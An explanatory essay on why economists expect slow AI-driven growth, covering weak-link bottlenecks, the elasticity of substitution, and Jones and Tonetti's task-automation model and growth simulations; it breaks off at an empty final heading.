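# Economic bottlenecks, missing capabilities and the speed of AI-driven growth

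## What does the bottleneck argument say?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could raise economic growth by doing more of the work people now do and by speeding up research into new technology. Many AI researchers and company heads expect a large effect within decades or even years, while many economists expect a much slower one. The economists' main reason is that producing anything takes many different inputs, and whichever stays scarce limits total output, however plentiful the others become. This is the bottleneck argument, which economists also call the problem of weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to it.

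The standard example comes from the history of computing. The growth economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desktops than in the 1970s. The managing editor of the journal that published the essay, writing on the blog Conversable Economist (2026), puts the change in terms of price. Computing power became 100 million times cheaper in half a century; would anyone who knew this in 1970 have forecast an economy that simply carried on as before? It did carry on. US income per person has grown at about 2% a year since the 1870s, a rate at which income roughly triples in 55 years, and the computer age left no visible mark on the trend. (Income here is gross domestic product, or GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year, divided by its population.)

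Productivity figures show how uneven the progress was. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. To find it, statisticians subtract the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of income, from the growth of output. Suppose capital earns 35% of income and grows by 4%, while labour earns 65% and grows by 1%. Together they account for about 2 points of growth, so if output grows by 3.25%, TFP grows by about 1.2%. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that TFP in US private business grew at that average annual rate from 1950 to 2023. Among makers of computers and electronics, TFP grew by 12.8% a year between 1987 and 2017, compared with 1.7% in retail trade.

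None of this proves that computers did little, because growth might have slowed without them. Jones, in the slides of a talk, allows that the great inventions of the past 150 years may have kept growth at 2% in this way. Either way, an enormous improvement in one input did not speed up overall growth, and economists had an explanation for that before the personal computer existed.

### Where the idea comes from

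In *Unbalanced Growth* (1967), the economist William Baumol used the example of a half-hour horn quintet. A performance takes two and a half hours of labour, and critics and audiences would object to any attempt to reduce that. As factories become more productive, wages rise across the economy, so orchestras must pay more to keep their players, and concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying services whose productivity rises slowly, those services take up a growing share of spending and slow overall growth. This process is called the Baumol effect. Baumol did not think there was a sharp line between activities with fast and slow productivity growth, since the jet aeroplane had made even travelling lecturers more productive.

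*Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient by a journalist and an AI researcher, applies the example to AI. In an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings, AI that makes writing 100 times faster might only double output. One way to get that figure is to suppose that half of all workers write, half build, and people want the two products in fixed proportions. Nearly all the writers can then move to construction, which almost doubles both the number of builders and total output. The gain stops there because there are no more writers to move.

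Computer engineers know the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the parts of a program that must run in sequence limit the gain from adding processors. If a share *p* of the running time becomes *s* times faster, the whole program becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

The result is 1.98 when *p* is 50% and *s* is 100, as in the economy of writers and builders. When *p* is 90%, the whole can't become more than ten times faster, however large *s* is.

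*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) added mistakes to the argument. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather made one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunction. In Kremer's model, the value of a product depends on the quality of each task multiplied together. If ten tasks each preserve 95% of the value, about 60% of it remains. If nine tasks are perfect and one fails half the time, 50% remains on average. Adding workers does not make up for low quality, just as two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* (Jones, 2011) later used a similar idea to account for 50-fold differences in income between countries.

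Aghion, Jones and Jones applied these ideas to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treated AI as the latest stage in a process of automation that began with the spinning jenny, and concluded that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They also applied the reasoning to research. If inventing something takes many steps and AI does only some of them, the remaining steps can hold back invention, just as construction holds back the economy of writers and builders.

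### The argument step by step

Stripped of its examples, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Producing an economy's output takes many different tasks.
2. The tasks are complements: a great deal more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.
3. AI will not do all of the tasks soon.
4. Therefore the tasks left over set the pace of growth.

A task is one of the separate pieces of work that together produce output, such as fitting the brakes in a car factory. The first premise is nearly a truism, but the argument must also show that a task AI cannot do is essential to output. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adopts a test for this from the economist Pascual Restrepo. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the economy does unlimited amounts of the task, or when one more unit of it becomes worth an unlimited amount. Electricity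 generation is plausibly a bottleneck. Performing horn quintets may not be, because an economy could grow very rich with the same number of concerts as today, and without the value of an extra concert rising without limit.

The premise about complements contains most of the argument's economics. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, written σ. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, like a car's engine and its wheels; when it is above 1, they are substitutes, like tea and coffee. The elasticity also determines how an input's share of spending changes when its price falls. If computing is a substitute for other inputs, firms respond to a lower price by using so much more of it that its share rises. If it is a complement, they use more, but not enough to offset the lower price, so its share falls. Jones and Tonetti found that the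 share of US business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computers are now used almost everywhere.

That is decent evidence for complements, but it has a weakness, because the share of income going to machines also depends on how many tasks they do. Aghion and colleagues describe a race between cheaper machines, which push the share down, and the automation of further tasks, which pushes it up. For most of the period since 2000, computers could not write, program or hold a conversation. If AI quickly widens the range of tasks they can do, the share could start to rise even if σ stays the same.

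In Jones and Tonetti's model, tasks complement one another, but a machine can fully replace a person within a task. Scarcity arises between tasks because more of one cannot easily make up for too little of another. A firm automates a task, switching it from labour to capital, when a machine becomes the cheaper way to do it. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so almost all the gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving faster than the person did.

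The third premise is the least stable because what AI cannot do changes over time. The long list of technical obstacles in The Gradient's essay dates from 2023. In slides from February 2026, Jones cited an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, that beat every human on the company's own two-hour coding exam, and stronger models have followed. Jones does not base the case on doubts about AI, and predicts in the same slides that AI will change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

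Each newly automated task leaves fewer still to automate. Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that growth will speed up as a result, but expects the large gains only once machines do the vast majority of the weak-link tasks. How long that takes depends on the speed of automation, and economists disagree about this. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can run away despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

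### Three versions of the argument

People use the word "bottleneck" for shortages in quite different places, and evidence about one of them often says little about the others.

The argument so far concerns the whole economy and is an objection to the prediction of explosive growth, which usually means growth of world output of about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the modern rate. Output doubles in a little over 23 years at 3% a year and in less than three years at 30%. Aghion and colleagues distinguish growth rates that rise without limit but stay finite at every date from a mathematical singularity, in which output becomes infinite by some fixed date. When tasks are complementary, their models give either result only if machines do every task, and even that may not be enough. A fully automated economy would still need power stations, for example. Computers became about 100 billion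 times faster between the Second World War and 2016, while power stations made modest gains and face a physical limit on how much heat an engine can turn into work.

In another version of the argument, the bottleneck is the computing power, or compute, that AI needs. Developers use compute to train a model on large amounts of data, and then to run it to answer questions or do work. Compute in turn requires chips, electricity and money. Even a system able to do every job in the economy could do only as much work as the available chips allowed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may come to limit compute. They also describe an opposing effect, in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. This kind of bottleneck can therefore loosen as AI succeeds.

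The last version is about AI research. Some researchers expect a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with the stock of chips and the number of human researchers held fixed. AI would find better algorithms, and these would make better AI, which would find still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues show how this loop could stall. Suppose the compute needed to build a model is the sum of what two processes use, and AI can improve only one of them. Once that process needs almost no compute, the other still needs as much as before, so overall efficiency stops rising. The formula for overall efficiency has the same form as Amdahl's law. They call the result a growth spurt, which ends unless AI starts to improve the other process as well. Researchers also need compute to test ideas, so a shortage of chips can slow the search for better algorithms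 even when ideas are plentiful.

One can accept any of these versions and reject another. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of AI that becomes very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can easily check the results, but is much worse at the rest of the economy's work. AI research would then accelerate while GDP hardly changed. The reverse could also happen, with AI research stalling for lack of compute while firms spend decades putting existing models to use.

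### Missing abilities and unautomated tasks

Engineers often describe a gap in AI as an ability that a system lacks, while economists describe the same gap as a task that firms still pay people to do. Jones gives the example of inverting matrices, the tables of numbers behind much scientific computing. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In AI research, Cunningham and colleagues mention a "lack of taste", meaning poor judgement of which ideas are worth trying, so people still have to make that choice.

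Radiology shows how much a few such tasks can matter. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Jones's explanation is that the job includes much besides reading scans. He thinks that automating even three quarters of a job's tasks can raise wages, because the remaining tasks can become more valuable. Automating all of them lowers wages, which Jones expects to happen to Uber drivers.

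Bottleneck tasks and missing abilities do not match one to one. A single missing ability can leave people in charge of tasks in hundreds of occupations, so one technical advance could remove many bottlenecks at once. That is a reason for caution about forecasts that assume machines will take over tasks one by one, as they did in the past. Cost, law and habit also keep people doing tasks that machines could do. The Gradient notes that the technology to replace train drivers on the London Underground, at least in part, has existed for decades, yet the drivers are still there and earn close to twice the national median. Counting the jobs people still hold therefore overstates what AI cannot do.

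## Why can a few unautomated tasks hold back a whole economy?

Whatever keeps a task in human hands, the harm to growth depends on how far an abundance of other things can make up for it. Economists express this with a production function, an equation that turns the amount done of each task into total output. For a list of *n* tasks, the one that Aghion and colleagues and Jones and Tonetti use comes down to

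*Y* = (*a*₁*X*₁ʳ + *a*₂*X*₂ʳ + … + *a*ₙ*X*ₙʳ)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here *Y* is the economy's output, *X*₁ is the amount of task 1 that people and machines do, and *a*₁ is a weight for that task's importance. The weights add up to 1, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution. The equation is called constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, because it assumes that σ is the same between any two tasks, however much of each the economy does.

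When σ is below 1, *r* is negative, and raising a large number to a negative power gives a small one. A task done in large quantities therefore adds almost nothing to the sum in brackets, while a scarce task adds a lot. The outer power is also negative, so a large sum means low output, and one scarce task can keep output low even when many others are plentiful.

### An economy with ten tasks

Suppose there are ten equally important tasks, with one unit of each, and σ = 1/2. Then *r* is −1, and output is 1 divided by the average of 1/*X* across the tasks. A car's average speed over ten equally long stretches of road follows the same formula, and the slow stretches affect it most because they take the most time. At the start, each task contributes 0.1 to that average, so the average and output are both 1.

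If one task becomes infinitely productive, its term falls to zero. The sum drops to 0.9 and output rises to 1/0.9, a gain of 11%. A tenfold improvement would raise output by 9.9%, so going from tenfold to infinite adds only about one percentage point. The same arithmetic helps explain why a 100-million-fold improvement in computers has had so little visible effect on GDP.

Later tasks raise output much more. Once nine of the ten are infinitely productive, the sum is 0.1 and output is ten times its original level. The ninth task alone raises it from five times that level to ten.

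In the example so far, the people who used to do those nine tasks are idle. Suppose instead that they all join the last task and are as good at it as the people already there. The economy now does ten units of that task, the sum falls to 0.01, and output is a hundred times its original level. The last task still limits the economy, but the limit is ten times higher than when nobody moved.

### The value of infinite productivity

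Nobody has a complete list of an economy's tasks and their weights, so Jones and Tonetti use spending instead. In a competitive market, each unit of a task earns what one more unit would add to output, so a task's share of total cost equals its term in the sum divided by the whole sum.

Now let a group of tasks with a combined cost share *s* become infinitely productive, and change nothing else. Their terms vanish, so the sum shrinks to 1 − *s* of its former size. Raising that to the power 1/*r* gives the factor by which output grows:

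(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. With σ = 1/2, the exponent is 1, and infinitely productive software raises output by 2%. Jones generalizes this in the slides of a talk, saying that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by that task's share of GDP. This rule holds only near σ = 1/2. With σ = 0.3, the value in the March 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, the gain from infinitely productive software is 0.9%.

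Cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, makes up a much larger share of the economy. Jones and Tonetti assume that it accounts for half of labour income, and so a third of GDP. With σ = 0.3, the formula gives a 19% gain in output, although they report 18%. Even if this third of the economy became free and unlimited, total output would rise by less than it does in ten years of normal growth at 2% a year.

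That result is very sensitive to σ. In slides from January 2026, also titled *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti used σ = 1/2 and got 50% for the same experiment. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post, they have since lowered σ to 0.2, which would give 11%. This drop within months came from the choice of σ and had nothing to do with what AI can do.

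Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) also reports a 19% gain, from Jones's journal essay, but for a different case. There, AI replaces all cognitive labour, and that labour makes up 50% of the economy's inputs. The formula also gives 19% for that share if σ is 0.2. The match is a coincidence, because the lower elasticity offsets the larger share.

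The software figure also needs care because the 2% is what the economy spends on software for the jobs it does now. Free software would spread into work that people do today, and the formula leaves this out because it holds the list of automated tasks fixed.

### If displaced workers find other jobs

The formula also assumes that nobody changes jobs, so in the cognitive example, workers who earned half of all labour income produce nothing after AI takes over their tasks. A simple extension of Jones and Tonetti's calculation lets these workers move to other jobs, but the result below is not theirs.

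In this example, cognitive labour, other labour and capital each account for a third of the economy's costs, and σ is 0.3, so *r* is −7/3. The term for cognitive labour falls to zero, and the term for capital stays at one third. If the displaced workers move to the remaining labour tasks and are as productive as the people already doing them, those tasks get twice as much labour, and their term shrinks from 0.333 to 0.066. The sum is then about 0.40, and output rises by 48%, compared with 19% if the displaced workers don't move.

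| σ | Software infinitely productive | Cognitive work infinitely productive, nobody moves | Cognitive work infinitely productive, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.30 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.38 | 4.68 |

The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level, with the amount of capital fixed. But capital would not stay fixed for long. After the workers move, capital is the scarcer input and its share of income jumps from a third to about five sixths, which gives firms a strong reason to build more. If they kept building until the ratio of capital to output returned to its original value, output would reach 2.7 times its starting level at σ = 0.3. The 19% figure rests on the same assumption about AI but allows the rest of the economy less time to adjust.

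That move could take time. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model it explicitly in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute. Workers who lose cognitive jobs must search for work elsewhere, and a software engineer may find it hard to become an electrician. In their most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. They also assume that the supply of capital responds only partly to higher returns.

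Some of the labour that AI saves goes back into the same kind of work instead of becoming available for other tasks. If AI helps a lawyer review a contract in less time, reviews become cheaper and clients order more of them. With Korinek and colleagues' σ of 0.5, about half of the saved labour is reabsorbed in this way.

The 19% is therefore best read as an estimate for the first few years, before people and capital have moved. Over decades it is too low, unless displaced workers turn out to be much worse at the remaining jobs. The 48% is probably too high, because it is based on the assumption that an accountant can wire a house as well as an electrician can.

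### The long run

Over decades the list of automated tasks would grow as well, and what happens then depends on where it stops.

If machines do every task, doubling the number of machines doubles the amount of every task done, so output doubles whatever the value of σ. Bayesian Investor similarly argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck. This holds for anything machines can produce, but σ would still matter for inputs that nobody can manufacture, such as land. Bayesian Investor also expects limits to remain, mostly in energy.

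When machines do all the work of producing goods, the economy grows by using machines to make more machines. Suppose it invests 20% of its output, its capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and 5% of the capital wears out each year, which are the values Jones and Tonetti use in their model. The capital stock then grows by 20%/2.5 − 5%, or 3% a year. If the machines become twice as productive, capital is worth only 1.25 years of output, and growth rises to 11%. Aghion and colleagues show that growth keeps accelerating as long as technology improves, and that output can become infinite in a finite time if machines also do all the research.

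The outcome is quite different if people must always do 5% of the tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that seems likely to stay human for decades include looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Infinite productivity on the other 95% multiplies output by 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 3.6 when σ is 0.3. Moving all workers to the remaining 5% multiplies output by another 20, for a total factor of about 72. These gains are relative to an economy in which people do every task, so a country that has already automated much of its work has less left to gain.

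After that, growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. Jones says in his slides that making 17 of 20 links in a chain infinitely strong can have modest effects. With equal links and σ = 0.3, output would rise 2.3-fold if no workers changed tasks, and about 15-fold if they all moved to the last three tasks. Neither increase looks modest compared with growth of 2% a year over the past century and a half, unless it takes a very long time.

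Coey (2025) warns that a low final growth rate doesn't mean an economy is poor or unchanged. Coey's example resembles the economy of writers and builders, with computer code in place of think-pieces. Overall growth falls to zero because code becomes so cheap that its share of spending vanishes. But by then code is superabundant, and Coey thinks people could be massively richer. If people want houses and code in fixed proportions, though, the gain is still only a doubling. A much larger gain requires a higher σ, or new products and better quality that GDP statistics miss.

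Aghion and colleagues consider a case between full automation and a permanent set of human tasks. Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so some tasks are always left. Workers crowd onto fewer and fewer tasks, and each task gets more labour. With σ = 1/2 and a constant population, growth settles at 2% a year if 1% of the remaining tasks are automated each year. In a simulation of this kind, capital's share of income climbs to about a third and stays there. Labour still earns about two thirds of all income while doing a fraction of the tasks that shrinks toward zero, because those tasks are essential and everything else has become cheap.

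This steady path requires that automation not be too fast relative to investment. If it is, capital's share can rise to 100%, and the economy behaves as if machines did everything. The path also requires that automation be the only kind of technical progress. If the machines improve as well, as tractors and computers have, growth would generally not stay steady. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations with such progress, growth rises faster and faster. Knowing that almost everything is automated is also not enough to predict growth, since Jones and Tonetti constructed examples in which the last task is never automated and found explosive growth in some and finite growth in others.

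### Is σ really below 1?

If σ were 1 or more, no task would be essential, and a single infinitely productive task would make output infinite. Aghion and colleagues apply similar reasoning to research. If machines could easily replace researchers, with σ above 1, accumulating ordinary capital would generally be enough to make growth explode, even without further automation. Growth has not exploded, which is a good reason to think that σ is below 1. But this doesn't help us choose between 0.3 and 0.9, and the formula gives very different answers for the two.

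To put a number on σ, Jones and Tonetti use studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. When wages rise, firms can shift spending from some tasks to others, and they can move tasks from people to machines. The elasticity between capital and labour reflects both responses, but σ reflects only the shift between tasks, so σ should be lower.

In the largest survey of these studies, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The estimates averaged 0.9. They attribute this high average to publication bias (journals' and authors' preference for certain results), comparisons between countries, and studies that leave out the equation for how firms choose their capital. After correcting for these problems, they estimate an average of 0.3.

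That correction matters a lot, because if σ were 0.9, infinitely productive cognitive work would multiply output by 38, even if nobody changed jobs. Jones and Tonetti cite other recent estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. All are below 1, but as upper limits they still allow σ to be well above 0.3.

Evidence on tasks is thinner. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, based on a 2019 study of three broad groups of occupations. They acknowledge that estimates range from below 1 to above it, and cite a study of occupations as an example. Their model also treats an AI's review of one contract and a person's review of a similar one as complements, whereas Jones and Tonetti's would treat them as perfect substitutes. The value of σ depends partly on how broadly tasks are defined, because phone calls substitute well for letters but communication does not substitute for housing.

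The falling share of income that goes to computers also suggests complements, though less clearly. Together, the evidence makes a value below 1 likely for broad kinds of work, but it does not justify a forecast as precise as 19%.

The estimates also don't measure what will happen over several decades of rapid change. They describe how firms respond to prices with the products and methods they have or can soon adopt. Over longer periods, people invent substitutes. Coey notes that Baumol himself observed that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance, which raised productivity spectacularly. Musicians still took as long as before to play the quintet, but millions of people could now hear them.

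In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas raises productivity across all tasks, so research can't target the task that is holding back the rest. In a later essay, Coey expects scarcity to create strong incentives to target that task. He also questions the assumption that machines only replace people within a task. An electrician who uses AI to find a fault may finish sooner, easing the bottleneck even though nobody has automated the work.

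People have long had an incentive to find substitutes for expensive labour, however, and they have often failed. The Gradient points out that health care and education have been getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods for decades. Anyone who found a good, cheap substitute for nurses or teachers would have made a fortune. AI may well succeed in parts of both fields because, unlike earlier machines, it can hold a conversation and explain a proof. Bayesian Investor goes much further and predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of Jones and Tonetti's "human" tasks are needed for growth. That forecast depends mainly on general-purpose robots, and estimates of σ cannot confirm or refute it.

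## How fast would growth rise if past automation is the guide?

A growth forecast depends on the elasticity of substitution and on how fast machines take over the remaining human tasks. Published estimates of AI's effect on growth differ mostly because of different assumptions about that speed.

Two estimates from 2024 covered only the next decade. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of work that AI would affect by the average cost saving, and concluded that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. In *AI and Growth*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data and, according to Jones and Tonetti, arrived at 0.7 points a year.

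It is too early to tell which forecast was right. They imply productivity gains of about 1% and 7% over ten years, but they differ by only 1.5 percentage points after two and a half years, and ordinary economic fluctuations can hide a difference of that size. Acemoglu's low figure does look harder to defend now than in 2024, because the range of work AI can do has grown a lot since then. Neither figure is a forecast of faster growth, since AI may only make up for older sources of progress as they run out.

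Jones and Tonetti look much further ahead. They estimate how much automation has contributed to growth since 1950, then project the same process into the future. The blog Future Economist points out that this extrapolates past automation, whereas economists used to extrapolate steady growth of 2%. Growth can therefore speed up in their model even if AI is no different from earlier automation. Jones and Tonetti call the paper preliminary, and the numbers have changed with each version. The March 2026 version has the fullest account.

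### Splitting past growth into people and machines

Jones and Tonetti divide TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + (capital's share of income × machines' lead).

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus any progress that helps all tasks equally, such as better products. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. This lead applies only to the tasks machines do, so it is weighted by capital's share of income.

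Official statistics for US private business since 1950 show TFP growth of 1.2% a year and an average capital share of 35%. They don't include the baseline or the lead, so Jones and Tonetti start from the productivity of labour as a whole, which they calculate from output per worker and labour's share of income. This grew by 2.3% a year. Some of that growth came from automation concentrating the same workforce on fewer tasks, rather than from people getting better at any task.

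How much this adds depends on σ. When machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks, labour productivity rises by 1/(1 − σ) percent, which is 1.43% if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. That accounts for growth of 2.4% a year, slightly more than the whole increase in labour productivity, and leaves −0.1% a year for the baseline. The machines' lead must then account for all of TFP growth, which is 1.3 points a year. Dividing that by capital's share of 0.35 gives a lead of 3.6 points a year, allowing for rounding.

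A baseline of about zero is consistent with workers being far better educated today than in 1950, because the official statistics have already subtracted the effect of education. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today would be than a graduate in 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays if neither had a computer, and they answer "probably not much".

The method also offers an explanation for why the productivity of capital as a whole fell by 1% a year over the same period, even though machines got better. In the model, automation spreads the capital stock over more and more tasks, so each task gets less of it.

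All this depends on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that the tasks machines take over next use, on average, at least as much labour as the other tasks people still do. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that what is hard for people, such as long calculations, tends to be easy for machines, and vice versa. If the assumption holds, the lead was at least 3.6 points. It could have been smaller if machines tended to take over tasks that needed little labour.

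### Dating automation with a language model

No statistical office records when machines took over a task, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for sources and writes reports, for what they call their "heroic measurement". They had considered hiring research assistants to go through the history of each industry instead.

They asked the model to list 100 or 150 essential tasks in each sector, depending on the version of the instructions. Each task had to be one that people could do, at least in principle, and that existed in 1950 as well as today. For car making, the examples in the instructions were engine assembly, fitting tyres and installing windscreens. They then asked it what percentage of each task machines did at ten-year intervals, and took a simple average across the tasks. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in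 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

The exercise is provisional. The model's instructions for car making refer to the fraction of *farms* that have automated each task, apparently a leftover from the agriculture version. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary, but the March paper gives no margin of error. The answer could also depend on how the list divides up the work, because splitting an automated task into five raises the average without any change in the factory.

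Work that did not exist in 1950, such as repairing computers, is missing from the lists. Jones and Tonetti treat such work as a new way of doing an old task. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. This keeps the model simple but leaves open whether new products create their own bottlenecks.

### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

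Jones and Tonetti used these estimates to calculate how much TFP would have grown if machines had kept improving but had never taken over another task. In private business, TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been at least 87% lower.

If machines had not taken over new tasks, their falling prices would have pushed capital's share of income almost to zero by 2023, rather than the actual 42%. Further improvements in machines would then hardly have mattered.

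| Sector and starting year | TFP growth, % a year | Remaining tasks automated, % a year | Machines' lead, points a year (at least) | TFP growth lost without further automation (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture, 1950 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers and electronics, 1987 | 12.8 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 57% |
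| Retail trade, 1987 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software and publishing, 1987 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 50% |

The machines' lead is above 3 points in every sector. The figure for private business in the last column is so high partly because the experiment starts in 1950, so losses build up for 37 more years than in most other sectors. Computer makers would have lost only 20% because up to 9 of their 12.8 points of growth are part of the baseline.

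The experiment assumes that inventors would have improved machines just as fast even if the machines had fewer uses. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research would probably have shifted. The 87% is therefore a way of accounting for past growth, and a poor guide to what would have happened without further automation.

### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which produces ideas that make people slightly better at their tasks and machines much better. As machines improve, they take over more tasks, which raises output and therefore spending on research. This loop is held back because new ideas get harder to find as the stock of ideas grows, and because σ stays at 0.3.

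In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, with a lead of 3.6 points. Growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060 people are 13% richer than on the old trend, equivalent to an extra 0.3 points of growth a year.

Jones and Tonetti ran this simulation with three endings: machines eventually do every task, people always keep 3% of the tasks, or the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. The three paths are almost identical for 75 years. If AI follows the historical pattern, whether some work will always need a human hardly affects a forecast for this century.

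In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Output becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential task. (No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so this marks the point where the model stops being useful.)

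The simulation's dates need care because it starts in 2020, and growth has not been 4.2% since then. If machines everywhere began to improve this quickly in 2027, the explosion would probably come in the 2060s.

Jones and Tonetti describe the two simulations as extremes, but faster scenarios than the second are easy to imagine. The second simulation takes the machines' lead from the computer industry but leaves out the other 9 percentage points of that industry's growth. In slides from May 2026, Jones calls it "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The machines in the March simulation, however, improve by about 10% a year, so their productivity takes seven years to double.

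### The condition for an explosion

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi), which measures how strongly output and research reinforce each other. They derive it for the case where the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it.

Suppose total output rises by 1%, and research spending rises with it. Because ideas get harder to find, the stock of ideas grows by only a third of a percent in the long run. When the machines' lead is 3.6 points, each extra percent of ideas raises income per person by about 2.9%, mostly through better machines and the additional investment they pay for. A third of that is about 0.95%, so Φ is 0.95. With the computer industry's lead, each extra percent of ideas raises income per person by 6.2%, and Φ is 2.06.

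When Φ is below 1, each round of the loop adds less than the one before, and growth settles down. Income per person then grows at a long-run rate of

Φ × *n* / (1 − Φ),

where *n* is population growth. With *n* at 1% a year and Φ at 0.95, the rate is 19% a year. So even the cautious simulation is heading for growth almost ten times as fast as today's, but it gets there so slowly that hardly any of the acceleration arrives this century. The long-run rate is also extremely sensitive when Φ is close to 1. It would be 9% if Φ were 0.90 and 49% if Φ were 0.98.

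When Φ is above 1, each round adds more than the last and growth explodes. That need not happen soon. In a simplified version of the model, the number of years until output becomes infinite is

1 / ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate).

The formula gives 23 years for the computer simulation, but the full simulation takes about 40 because machines need time to work through the weak links. Under the formula, if growth starts at 2% a year, output becomes infinite within 20 years only if Φ, the strength of the loop, is at least 3.5.

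### How much depends on the measurements?

Jones and Tonetti repeated their accounting with an automation rate half as high as ChatGPT's estimate. In private business, the lower limit on how much faster machines improved than people drops from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The baseline rises to as much as 1.1% a year, nearly all of TFP growth. In software, the lower limit becomes negative, so machines could have improved more slowly than people. Jones and Tonetti leave the cells for lost growth blank in this case.

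This is the paper's most serious weakness. If the automation rate were half as high, machines would have done about 64% of the tasks in private business in 2023, instead of 81%. I doubt that anyone could rule out either figure by looking at the economy. Yet if the figure is 81%, automation was the source of most growth since 1950, while if it is 64%, automation could have contributed very little.

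Other values of σ change the result less, but high values are hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's automation rate. At σ = 0.1, stopping automation in 1950 would have cut private business TFP growth by at least 57%. At σ = 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use, it would have cut growth by 134%, so productivity would have fallen. The baseline would then be −0.9% a year at best. Over 73 years, people's skill at their tasks and the general efficiency of the economy would together have fallen by almost half. That is hard to believe, so either σ is well below 0.5 or ChatGPT's automation rate is too high.

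The verdict on explosion is more fragile still. Jones and Tonetti give a rule of thumb that ties Φ to the data:

Φ ≈ (people's rate of improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / initial growth of output.

They assume that people improve by 0.5% a year and that output initially grows by 3%. With an automation rate of 1.7%, Φ crosses 1 when σ is about 0.32, barely above the 0.3 they use. No estimate of σ is precise enough to show whether the economy is above or below that threshold.

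The paper's revisions support this. In Jones and Tonetti's slides from January 2026, σ was 0.5 and Φ was 1.40, so growth eventually exploded even if AI merely continued past patterns. By March, σ was 0.3 and growth no longer exploded in that scenario. The forecast for the next few decades changed little, with the gain in income by 2060 falling from 19% to 13%. The slow start is therefore the more robust result, provided that AI does follow the historical pattern.

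### Will AI follow the past?

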